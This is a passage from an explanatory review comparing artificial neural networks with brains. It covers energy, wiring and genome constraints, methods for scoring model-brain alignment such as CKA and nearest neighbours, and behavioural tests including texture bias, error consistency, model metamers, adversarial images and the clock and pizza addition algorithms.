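In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) extend the result to networks whose units communicate in pulses, as neurons do. Most AI training has no comparable penalty on activity, although developers often penalize large weights.

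### Firing rates and noise

A neuron can't fire a negative number of times. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that this limit, combined with a limit on energy, helps explain why many neurons each respond to a single feature of a situation.

Suppose two neurons must encode how warm and how bright a place is. Warmth and brightness vary independently from −1 to 1, with all values equally likely. If one neuron encodes warmth and the other brightness, each needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going below zero. If energy is the square of the firing rate, each neuron uses an average energy of 1² + 1/3 ≈ 1.33, where 1/3 is the variance of the signal.

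Now suppose the neurons encode mixtures:

neuron 1 = 0.8 × warmth − 0.6 × brightness + baseline

neuron 2 = 0.6 × warmth + 0.8 × brightness + baseline

They carry the same information, but without a baseline each could fall to −1.4. With a baseline of 1.4, each uses 1.4² + 1/3 ≈ 2.29, about 72% more than each neuron in the other pair. If firing rates could be negative, neither pair would need a baseline and both would use the same energy.

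Whittington and colleagues proved that specialized neurons incur the lowest total penalty when activity cannot be negative and both activity and weights are penalized. They tested this by training simple networks on mixtures of six independent quantities. With all three limits in place, each unit came to represent one quantity. When the researchers removed any one limit, the units represented mixtures. In deeper networks with distorted inputs, only the later layers separated the quantities.

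A second theorem covers networks that, like these, never receive the separate quantities directly. The current version of the paper corrects this theorem by adding two assumptions that the published version left out. Each neuron's activity must be a linear function of the quantities, and the total strength of the output weights must be fixed. The theorem is therefore a weaker guide to brains and large AI models than it first seemed, though the experiments still show the effect in some nonlinear networks.

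The effect also depends on the animal's surroundings. Rats have grid cells for their position in a room and *object-vector cells*, which fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. The theory predicts separate groups of cells if objects move between visits, because a rat's position in the room is then nearly independent of its position relative to the objects. It doesn't predict this separation if the objects never move, since the two positions are no longer independent.

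Like biological neurons, the units in many artificial networks cannot have negative activity, because they turn negative sums into zero. But a transformer's residual stream, the running total that its layers add to, can hold negative numbers, so the argument does not apply there.

Large signals that cancel each other out are a problem for brains because the noise in them doesn't cancel. Suppose a neuron receives two copies of the same signal, with weights of 10 and −10, and each copy has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The signals cancel, but the neuron still receives noise of about 1.4. With weights of 1 and −1, the noise is only about 0.14. Ali and colleagues show that noise therefore makes their energy objective favour small weights. AI training has its own sources of randomness, such as dropout, but developers can switch dropout off after training, while a brain stays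 noisy throughout its life.

### Wiring and cortical maps

In an ordinary network layer, we can swap any two units along with their connections and nothing changes. Whittington and Dorrell point out that this is no longer true if training penalises long connections more than short ones. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, which may be why nearby neurons often do similar work.

In 2023 Achterberg and colleagues gave the units of recurrent networks positions in space and penalized strong connections between distant units. The penalty also depended on a connection's role in communication across the whole network. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, credit that work with showing that such limits lead networks towards structures and activity found in the cortex. *Paying the price for reach*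 (2025) applies the same penalty to networks of 50, 100 and 200 units in a foraging task, and reports that the emergence of efficient wiring depends on network size.

Beyh and colleagues compared three kinds of network, each with 100 units that represented regions of the left half of the human brain. The networks had to remember a pattern and respond when it reappeared among three test patterns. The first kind had no spatial limits. The second received its input only through visual regions and gave its answer only through higher regions. The third had the same restriction, and training also pushed its connections to reflect the distances between regions in real brains.

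| Network | Accuracy (chance is 33%) | Training rounds until performance settled |
|---|---|---|
| No spatial limits | 92% | 4,019 |
| Restricted input and output | 74% | 21,150 |
| Restricted input and output, with brain distances | 76% | 11,729 |

Only the third kind of network did better than chance at predicting brain scans of people doing a similar memory task. The most accurate networks did not, so the task alone did not make a network's activity brain-like. Adding distances also helped the restricted networks learn faster, which suggests that a limit can guide learning as well as hinder it.

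However, the researchers had built the layout of the human brain into the third kind of network, so some resemblance was to be expected. They therefore trained 200 more networks with scrambled layouts in which nearby regions were still similar. These also predicted the scans better than chance, but less well than networks with the real layout, so part of the match came from spatial smoothness in general.

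Spatial limits may also explain the maps in the visual cortex, where neurons that prefer similar edge angles lie close together and some larger areas respond mainly to faces or scenes. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex* (2024), Margalit and colleagues gave the units of an image network positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. They chose these positions using the activity of an already trained network, then kept them fixed, according to *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (2025). The new network learned from unlabeled images, with a second objective that encouraged nearby units to respond alike.

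This single model reproduced maps in both early and later visual areas. Its responses were more brain-like than those of networks without the spatial objective, and it needed shorter connections between areas. The spatial objective therefore affected what the units represented as well as where they were located.

But a map can form without the network learning anything new. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) arranged the representations of an already trained network smoothly on a sheet, and areas that preferred faces and scenes appeared. A face area in the brain therefore does not by itself show that evolution specified a separate module for faces. A network with no face area may still represent faces in much the same way as a network that has one.

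### The genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and can carry at most two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity, so genes must specify rules for building a brain rather than a full list of its connections. This may favour simple circuits that repeat, and it leaves much for the animal to learn.

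Shuvaev and colleagues explored this limit in 2024 by compressing the weights of trained networks into much smaller networks that acted as genomes. Each genome network generated the starting weights of a larger network. Some of the larger networks performed well before any training of their own, much as a newborn animal has useful abilities. On more complex problems, compression also helped the larger networks learn new tasks.

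AI developers do not have to work within this limit. The code that defines a language model's architecture can be short, but developers can start a new version from all the weights of the old one, whereas a parent cannot pass on a lifetime of learning in this way.

### Bodies, childhood and death

Other limits concern a person's whole life, and are harder to add to a network.

A body must keep its temperature, water and energy within narrow ranges, and many theories of emotion start from these needs. A language model's training has no direct equivalent, since the model can go on running without keeping anything inside itself within safe limits. A robot that must return to its charger is closer to a body in this respect.

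Human vision also develops slowly, starting with blurred images that have little colour and sharpening over years. Bosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lu and colleagues trained image networks on a similar progression. The networks came to recognize objects more by their shape, as people do, whereas most image networks rely more on texture. Developers sometimes order training data from easy to hard, but most do not imitate how a child's senses mature.

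During this long childhood, people depend on others for food, protection and knowledge. This dependence may help explain attachment, teaching and concern for reputation. Language models also depend on people, since they learn from human text and developers keep them running. But a child may die without its parents' care, while a model doesn't need to keep anyone's affection to predict text.

Finally, in a later version of his argument, Griffiths names a finite lifespan as one of the two basic limits on human lives, because it forces people to learn from limited data. It also means that someone who spends ten years on a failed project can't get them back. Training runs end and companies retire old models, but a company can store a model's weights and run it again, or start a second copy that makes a different choice.

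If Whittington and Dorrell are right that details such as pulses and ion channels rarely affect the brain's algorithms, AI systems that lack many such details could still develop similar representations under shared task constraints. But Whittington and Dorrell's cases concern how neurons encode position, images and short sequences. A body's needs or the risk of death could have little effect on edge detectors but a large effect on fear.

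### Limits that only AI systems have

AI systems also face limits that brains don't. A language model receives text as tokens, so it doesn't have direct access to the letters in a word. It can process text only up to a fixed length at once. Its weights normally stay the same in use, so it can't gradually learn from a conversation as a person does, unless developers store notes for it or train it again. Some designs are hard to train by gradient descent. AI chips work best on large blocks of identical calculations, which favours designs that can be computed this way.

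Engineers can also use methods that brains can't. Many image networks apply one set of weights at every position in an image, so what they learn about an edge on the left also works on the right. Bosch and colleagues note that a brain can't copy its connections in this way. These limits and freedoms may give AI systems quirks of their own, such as spelling mistakes that a person with the same vocabulary would not make.

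### Are computing costs the same kind of limit?

AI systems also face limits on energy, time and memory. Developers pay for chips and electricity, and they want answers to be quick and cheap. But a limit shapes what a network learns only if it affects training, and many of these limits affect only which designs developers choose.

A neuron that stays silent, for example, saves some of the energy it would use to fire. On most AI hardware, multiplying by zero takes the same operation as multiplying by any other number, so a silent unit saves little electricity, and the loss doesn't include electricity use anyway. To save energy, a developer may choose a smaller model or switch on only part of a large one for each token. These choices restrict the network, but unlike the objective Ali and colleagues used, they don't reward each unit for staying silent.

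People and language models also differ in how they use time. A person can answer an easy question quickly and think longer about a hard one, while a standard transformer does about the same amount of calculation for a token that finishes a common phrase as for one that begins the answer to a difficult sum. *Less is More* (2025) attributes the apparent speed of language models to heavy parallel computing, after training that can last for weeks, whereas limited energy restricts how much the brain can hold in working memory. Developers can add computing power by buying more chips, but people have no comparable way to expand their working memory.

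Some limits on AI systems resemble human ones. A network has a fixed number of weights, so it must compress what it learns. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can penalize long reasoning during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way has to trade accuracy against time, as a student does in an exam, which gives us some reason to expect it to take shortcuts. Its shortcuts may differ from the student's, however, because different things are hard for each of them. For example, the student must work to keep a 12-digit number in mind, while the model can look back at it in the text.

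## Comparisons of models with brain recordings

Beyh and colleagues judged their networks partly by how well they predicted brain scans. Researchers run similar tests on models not designed to resemble a brain. They show the same images or sentences to a model and to people or monkeys, record the activity in both, and measure how similar it is. Such comparisons can cover hundreds of existing models, some very large. But researchers can rarely retrain these models with one thing changed, so they mostly rely on correlations to explain why some resemble brains more than others.

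Recordings from people often come from fMRI, a scanning method that detects changes in blood oxygen where the brain becomes more active. Each point in a scan combines the activity of a great many neurons. In monkeys, electrodes can record neurons directly.

### Three ways to score a match

One method is *linear prediction*. Researchers look for a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts how strongly a neuron responds to an image. They choose the weights using some of the images, then test the predictions on the others. They usually repeat this for every layer and report the one that predicts best. Brain-Score, an online benchmark that ranks vision models, uses this method.

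*Representational similarity analysis* compares a model with a brain without fitting any weights. For every pair of images, researchers measure how different the model's two patterns of activity are and record these distances in a table. They make a second table from the brain recordings and check whether the tables agree. If images of a cat and a dog produce similar activity in both systems, and an image of a bus produces very different activity, the tables will be alike even though one system has units and the other has neurons. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is a related measure that compares tables of similarities and gives a score between 0 and 1.

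The third method uses only *nearest neighbors*. For each image, researchers list the 10 other images with the most similar activity in the model, do the same for the brain or for a second model, and count the images that appear in both lists. If there are 1,000 images and the two systems are unrelated, each image in the first list has a 10 in 999 chance of being in the second, so the lists share about 1% of their images by chance.

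Huh and colleagues used this measure, so their top score of 0.16 means that the lists for a language model and a vision model shared 1.6 of their 10 neighbors on average, about 16 times the chance level. They leave open whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not predict them perfectly. If a monkey sees the same photograph twice, its neurons respond a little differently each time. Researchers use such repeats to estimate the best score any model could reach, called the *noise ceiling*, and often divide a model's score by it. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.8 and a model reaches 0.4, its adjusted score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the ceiling is only 0.1, a model that reaches 0.1 has an adjusted score of 1, although it explains 1% of the variation in the recording.

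### The first matches

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues compared image networks with neurons in monkeys' *inferior temporal cortex*, a late stage of visual processing important for recognizing objects. The most surprising result, which Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, was that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict the neurons' own responses. The network's layers also followed the order of the brain's visual areas, with its middle and late layers matching middle and late visual regions, according to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023).

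Also in 2014, Wehbe and colleagues found a word-by-word match between early language models and the brain activity of people reading a story. Schrimpf and colleagues extended such comparisons to transformers in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They took the match with human language areas as support for the idea that the brain also works by prediction.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest that language models match brains because their representations are general enough to be useful for many purposes, not because predicting words is special. If they are right, a model trained on a quite different task could match the brain equally well, so we could not infer from a match which task the brain performs.

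### Six hundred and thirty models

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether better models are more brain-like. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI scans of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received a caption for each one. The researchers measured a model's alignment as its average CKA score in the 5% of brain regions it matched best.

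Among language models, alignment correlated at 0.89 with performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Among vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Squaring these correlations shows that performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in alignment among the language models and 28% among the vision models.

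Four people is a small sample, but each of them saw thousands of photographs, and the results were almost identical for all four, so a fifth person looking at photographs would probably give similar results. We can't assume the results would also hold for people who are talking or making decisions.

The models are also not all independent of one another. Many of the 36 language models belong to the same few families, and some are retrained versions of others, so they had much in common from the start, as the anole lizards did.

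Larger models tend to do better on tests, so performance is also confounded with size. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, slides for a 2026 conference, Shen and colleagues report correlations of 0.54 for language models and 0.31 for vision models after controlling for size. Performance therefore accounts for about 29% and 10% of the remaining variation. They conclude that capability matters rather than size. But the drop suggests that much of the original correlation reflected size, or something that goes with it, such as the amount of training data.

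The people in the scanner saw pictures and read nothing, so the language result also doesn't show how the brain processes language. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, the result reflects "visual-semantic alignment", meaning that the models and the brain represent the content of a scene in similar ways.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In language models, alignment levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests were about half their final level. Earlier alignment helped predict later performance in nine of ten statistical tests, while earlier performance helped predict later alignment in three of ten. In the 2025 version of the paper, Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. The conference abstract describes them only as an early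 correlate of learning. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because alignment could rise before performance without causing it to improve.

### Similarity between unrelated networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Brbić told EPFL, her university in Switzerland, that they began by asking why two untrained, independent networks should score above zero.

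Part of the answer is *width*, the number of units in a layer. When a network has many more units than there are test images, random activity makes every image about equally different from every other. Two such networks therefore produce similar tables of distances. In the simplest case, where both networks have *d* units with independent random activity and researchers use *n* images, the expected CKA score is about

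*d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 images, this gives 0.2 for networks with 256 units and 0.8 for networks with 4,096. The chance level for nearest neighbors depends only on the length of the lists and the number of images, not on network width.

Model depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 100 layers each allow 10,000. The highest of 10,000 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

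To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images so that each caption went with the wrong picture, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took a score *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. The calibrated score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

where *s* is the original score, and anything below *τ* counts as zero. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if *τ* is 0.1, but only 0.17 if *τ* is 0.4.

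They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA alignment with vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. When alignment was measured by nearest neighbors instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So better language models matched vision models more closely on which items are most alike, but there was little evidence that they matched more closely on the overall arrangement of items. They didn't match on the exact distances between neighbors either. For example, two models may both place a wolf next to a husky but differ in how close the two are and how far both are from a bus.

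*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) later found that if models only have to agree roughly, they still align in both neighbors and overall arrangement, and both kinds of alignment tend to be stronger for larger vision models. Both weaken as the required agreement becomes stricter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares four studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they used different criteria.

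This recalibration did not include brain recordings, so it does not refute Shen and colleagues. They also used CKA without such a correction, but width should inflate their scores less because they had up to 24,980 photographs per person instead of 1,024. Nearest-neighbor measures also ranked their models in much the same order as CKA. Shuffling the photographs would show how much of the remaining trend is due to chance similarity.

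### When better models match less well

For some recordings, the relationship between a model's performance and its match to the brain has reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that vision models on Brain-Score became better at predicting neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Models with higher accuracy predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a 2023 model that classified images more accurately than people, matched the neurons about as well as a much weaker model from 2019.

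*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same trade-off with 135 networks and recordings from two other monkeys. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, but the researchers moved each image around to measure the response to every part of it. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, but in the most accurate networks, even the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background.

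The team tested whether the networks' poor match to the monkeys' neurons came from their design or their training. Volunteers had marked the parts of photographs that they found important for recognizing the object, and the researchers trained six networks to rely on those parts as well as to name the object. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others did. Their designs were ordinary, so the poor match of other networks must come largely from training. But the improvement came from imitating people, not from convergence. It extended to monkeys presumably because people and monkeys inherited similar visual systems.

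A likely reason that the most accurate networks are not the most brain-like is that ImageNet and animal vision stop being the same task at high accuracy. A watermark or a typical background can help a network label a photograph from the internet, but watermarks don't help a monkey find fruit. The contravariance principle might lead us to expect the most accurate networks to be the most brain-like, since very high accuracy is harder to achieve, but making a task harder should make a network more brain-like only if brains face the same difficulty.

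Shen and colleagues found no such reversal, although they took their vision models from the same public library that Linsley and colleagues used in 2025. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that vision models that generalize better are more like human brains and more like one another. Both studies used fMRI scans of people, whereas the reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys' neurons. Shen and colleagues also used a different similarity measure. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

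For language, the match between models and brain recordings seems to level off rather than reverse. In a poster, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues describe following models of eight sizes through training and comparing them with five sets of brain recordings. They focused on the *language network*, the brain areas that specialize in understanding and producing language. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), they report that alignment with this network followed *formal competence*, such as knowledge of grammar, more closely than *functional competence*, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. A model that already writes grammatical sentences can therefore become much better at reasoning without becoming much more like the language network. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in the middle layers of their language models, where alignment rose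 early in training and then fell moderately.

### What a match can show

Very different models often get similar scores. Bosch and colleagues note that this happens especially when researchers use a flexible method to map a model's activity onto the brain's. Linear prediction is one such method, because two weakly aligned networks can predict any neuron equally well even if none of their units match. A high score shows that the model contains the information needed to predict the neuron, but not that it organizes or uses this information as the brain does.

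In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on fMRI scans of four early and middle visual areas. The networks could predict the scans without representing the areas as successive stages. So although the layers of earlier networks followed the brain's order, a network doesn't need that order to predict brain activity well.

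A match can also come from something simple that affects both systems. If long sentences produce more activity in a model and in a brain, sentence length alone will create a correlation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses Feghhi and colleagues' reanalysis of fMRI data and argues that, if the reanalysis is correct, current scores do not show that language models and brains share a mechanism.

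Reaching the noise ceiling doesn't establish that a model is psychologically like humans either. Shen's team report in their slides that the best language models reach it in 88% of brain regions, while Bosch and colleagues write that models in recent work rarely reach it. Many of the regions in that 88% may respond only weakly to photographs, which would make their ceilings low and easy to reach.

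Experimental interventions provide stronger evidence than correlations. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based model to choose sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the language network. The sentences had the predicted effect on new participants, so the model had captured something real about the network. What it captured may be fairly simple, because the network's response depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. In another experiment, researchers shifted language models' activations along directions that the models shared with brain scans of people doing tasks. This raised the models' accuracy on reasoning problems by up to 13 percentage points.

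None of these results is direct evidence about biases or motives. Shen and colleagues found an especially close match between language models and limbic regions, which people often associate with emotion. But the volunteers were only looking at photographs, and the researchers interpret the match as a sign of abstract meaning. A model and a brain may both represent snakes as similar to one another, whether or not either has anything like a fear of them.

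To study a motive such as hunger, researchers would have to record how it changes the brain's response, for example by scanning people as they look at a picture of bread before and after lunch. A language model that reads a caption for that picture twice will normally have the same activations both times, unless other text in its input affects them as hunger affects the brain's response.

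## Tests for different mechanisms behind equal performance

Suppose two postal workers both sort every letter correctly. One reads the addresses, and the other recognizes regular customers' handwriting and remembers where they usually send letters. The difference would show only when a regular customer wrote to someone new. Similarly, when a person and a network score equally well, researchers choose inputs on which the two should disagree if they work differently. These inputs can expose differences that brain-alignment scores miss.

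### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They started with photographs of objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People also classified almost all of these correctly. The researchers then used the photographs to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

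Networks can rely on texture because the training task allows it. One version of ResNet-50 could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, but its five best guesses included the right label for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the category. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on these images, its five best guesses included the right label only 10% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same images chose the category that matched the shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. The original task therefore had at least two solutions, and changing the images ruled one out.

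Newer vision models can recognize images that have lost most of their texture. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models on six new distortions, two of which destroy most of an image's texture. The best models did about as well as the best people on those two, although people still did better than every model on the strongest version of one of the two, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. These results don't show which cue the models would follow if texture and shape conflicted.

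### Shared mistakes

Two systems with the same accuracy may get different inputs wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with *error consistency*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two systems agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 photographs and get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect them to share four. Each would then make 16 mistakes that the other doesn't, and they would agree on the remaining 68 photographs. If they actually share 12 mistakes, each makes eight that the other doesn't, so they agree on 84 photographs and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means they got exactly the same photographs wrong.

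On the images with conflicting cues, average consistency was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops, was designed to resemble the visual system and had led the Brain-Score ranking, but its consistency with people was only 0.066. It made largely the same mistakes as ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, with a consistency of 0.711. Even high consistency would not prove that two systems use the same method.

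*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate systems as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap in their errors. In the example above, the network's mistakes are as humanlike as if it had copied half of its answers from the person.

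Unequal accuracy limits the score. If a person gets 60% of the images right and a network gets 90%, they can agree on at most 70% of them. They would agree on 58% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. A network can therefore score low partly because it is more accurate than people. Klein and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier comparisons of people with 52 networks. They still found a gap between people and networks, but many differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise. In the Brain-Score ranking of error consistency, any of the top ten networks could have been the second most humanlike.

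### What a network cannot tell apart

A screen can show yellow without producing any yellow light, because a mixture of red and green light has the same effect on the colour-sensitive cells of the eye. Psychologists call physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart *metamers*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks instead of people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

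They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage of processing. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random noise image, keeping the network's weights fixed, until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Every later stage depends only on this one, so the later activations matched too, and the network put both images in the same category.

Anything that recognizes objects has to ignore some differences, such as the direction of the light. If a network ignores only what people also ignore, people should be able to recognize its metamers, which are inputs generated to produce the same response in the network as a natural image or sound. People often could when the metamers matched the original at an early stage of the network. But for metamers from the last stages of ten vision networks, people's choices among 16 categories were close to chance, and many of the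 images looked like noise. The ten included the networks then ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at predicting neural responses. Late-stage metamers from two networks that recognized spoken words also sounded like noise. So a network can reproduce human quirks in classic listening experiments and still differ from people on sounds that those experiments never included.

The task doesn't seem to require these differences. When people couldn't recognize one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. If object recognition required a network to confuse a photograph of a dog with a particular pattern of noise, other networks trained to recognize objects should confuse them too. Each network had developed some peculiarities of its own, which we could not have predicted from the task or from human vision.

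Training ResNet-50 on images in the style of paintings made it rely on shape but did not make its metamers easier to recognize. A network can therefore become more humanlike on one test but not on another.

### Changes too small to see

A photograph of a panda altered so that a network labels it a gibbon is an *adversarial image*. Changes too small for people to see can have this effect because they add up. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose each value can range from 0 to 1, and a unit gives each one a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lowers those with negative weights by 0.01, the unit's sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. That may be enough to change the label, although each value has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

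Developers can reduce this weakness by adding correctly labeled adversarial images to the training data. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, this training made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognize, but late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognize than ordinary photographs.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that ordinary training leaves out something about human vision. People see a cat from near and far, in and out of focus, with eyes that are always moving, while a classifier learns from a fixed grid of pixels and a label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore gave their classifiers each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to four, with random noise and small shifts in position. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because altering a picture of a dog so that the last layer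 classifies it as a car may leave the middle layers still responding as they would to a dog.

The lower resolutions help explain why attacks on these classifiers, such as the elephant with green skin and spikes, made more sense to people. If an attack makes neighboring pixels alternately lighter and darker, the changes cancel out when the program averages those pixels to make a coarser copy. To affect all four copies, an attack has to include larger patterns, which people can see. This suggests that ordinary classifiers make strange errors partly because they lack a constraint that people face, the need to recognize objects at many levels of detail.

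Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that one such classifier still labelled about 72% of small photographs correctly under a standard set of attacks. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that attacks designed for this defence could fool it. The added constraint changed which errors were easy to find, but it did not give the classifiers human-like vision.

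Resistance to adversarial changes also doesn't fully predict whether people can recognize a network's metamers. Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet that resisted these changes equally well. One began with fixed edge filters modeled on the primary visual cortex. The other blurred its signals before reducing their resolution, to avoid creating false patterns. People recognized the second network's metamers much more often, so copying the brain's edge detectors was less effective than blurring at making the whole network more humanlike.

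### The clock and the pizza

We rarely know exactly how a network works, so it's hard to check what these tests reveal. Small networks trained to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, are an exception. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that these networks can learn two different algorithms.

Both algorithms place each number at a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees from the top and 5 is at 150 degrees. The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. This gives 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network stores positions as coordinates, so it has to add the angles *α* and *β* by multiplication:

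cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

The *pizza* algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, this midpoint lies in the direction of 7, and so does the midpoint for 8 and 6. For 0 and 2, it lies in the direction of 1, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 2, and their midpoints are all on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

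Both algorithms can give the right answer every time, but the midpoint is harder to assign to a line when it is close to the centre. On a circle with a radius of 1, its distance from the centre is

|cos((*α* − *β*)/2)|

On a clock face with a radius of 1, the midpoint between two numbers is 0.97 from the centre if they are one hour apart and 0.26 if they are five hours apart. For opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the answer. A network can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one are closer together on another. How strongly it favours the right answer will still depend on how far apart the two numbers are, which should not happen with the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart.

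Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The clock algorithm multiplies values from the two inputs, which is easier with *attention*, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token contributes. When the researchers replaced attention with a plain average, networks learned the pizza algorithm. Both kinds of network did the same task and arranged the numbers in a circle, but they used the circle differently. We could not have learned how a network added just by finding the circle, just as we could not learn from finding grid cells that band cells were doing the path integration.

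### Agreement before the answer

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a similar difference between language models. They gave 16 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. Among the 14 smaller models, the average CKA similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

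The evidence is weaker than for addition, because nobody knows which algorithms these models use. The later layers also prepare an answer in each model's own tokens, so those layers could differ even if the models reasoned the same way. Elsewhere the paper gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274. The high score for the earlier layers may not mean much. Gröger and colleagues' formula gives a score of about 0.79 for two unrelated networks with 3,000 units per layer, compared on 800 problems. Usama and Chang themselves found that untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which they attribute to the models' shared architecture.

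The researchers also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A classifier trained to predict one model's successes predicted another model's with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that best predicted success, only 1.5% of answers changed in one test and 5.5% in another. Two models may therefore encode the same information without basing their answers on it.

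Usama and Chang also found that, overall, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and a nearest-neighbor measure showed the same pattern. Mathematics was an exception, with a similarity of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. The contravariance principle would predict this, but they thought of the explanation after seeing the result. Also, even simple addition can have more than one good method, as the clock and pizza methods show.

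### Unfair tests and shrinking gaps

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines can perform differently on a test without differing in the ability it is meant to measure. For example, people may overlook an adversarial change to an image because their eyes can't register it, even if they recognize objects in much the same way as a neural network.

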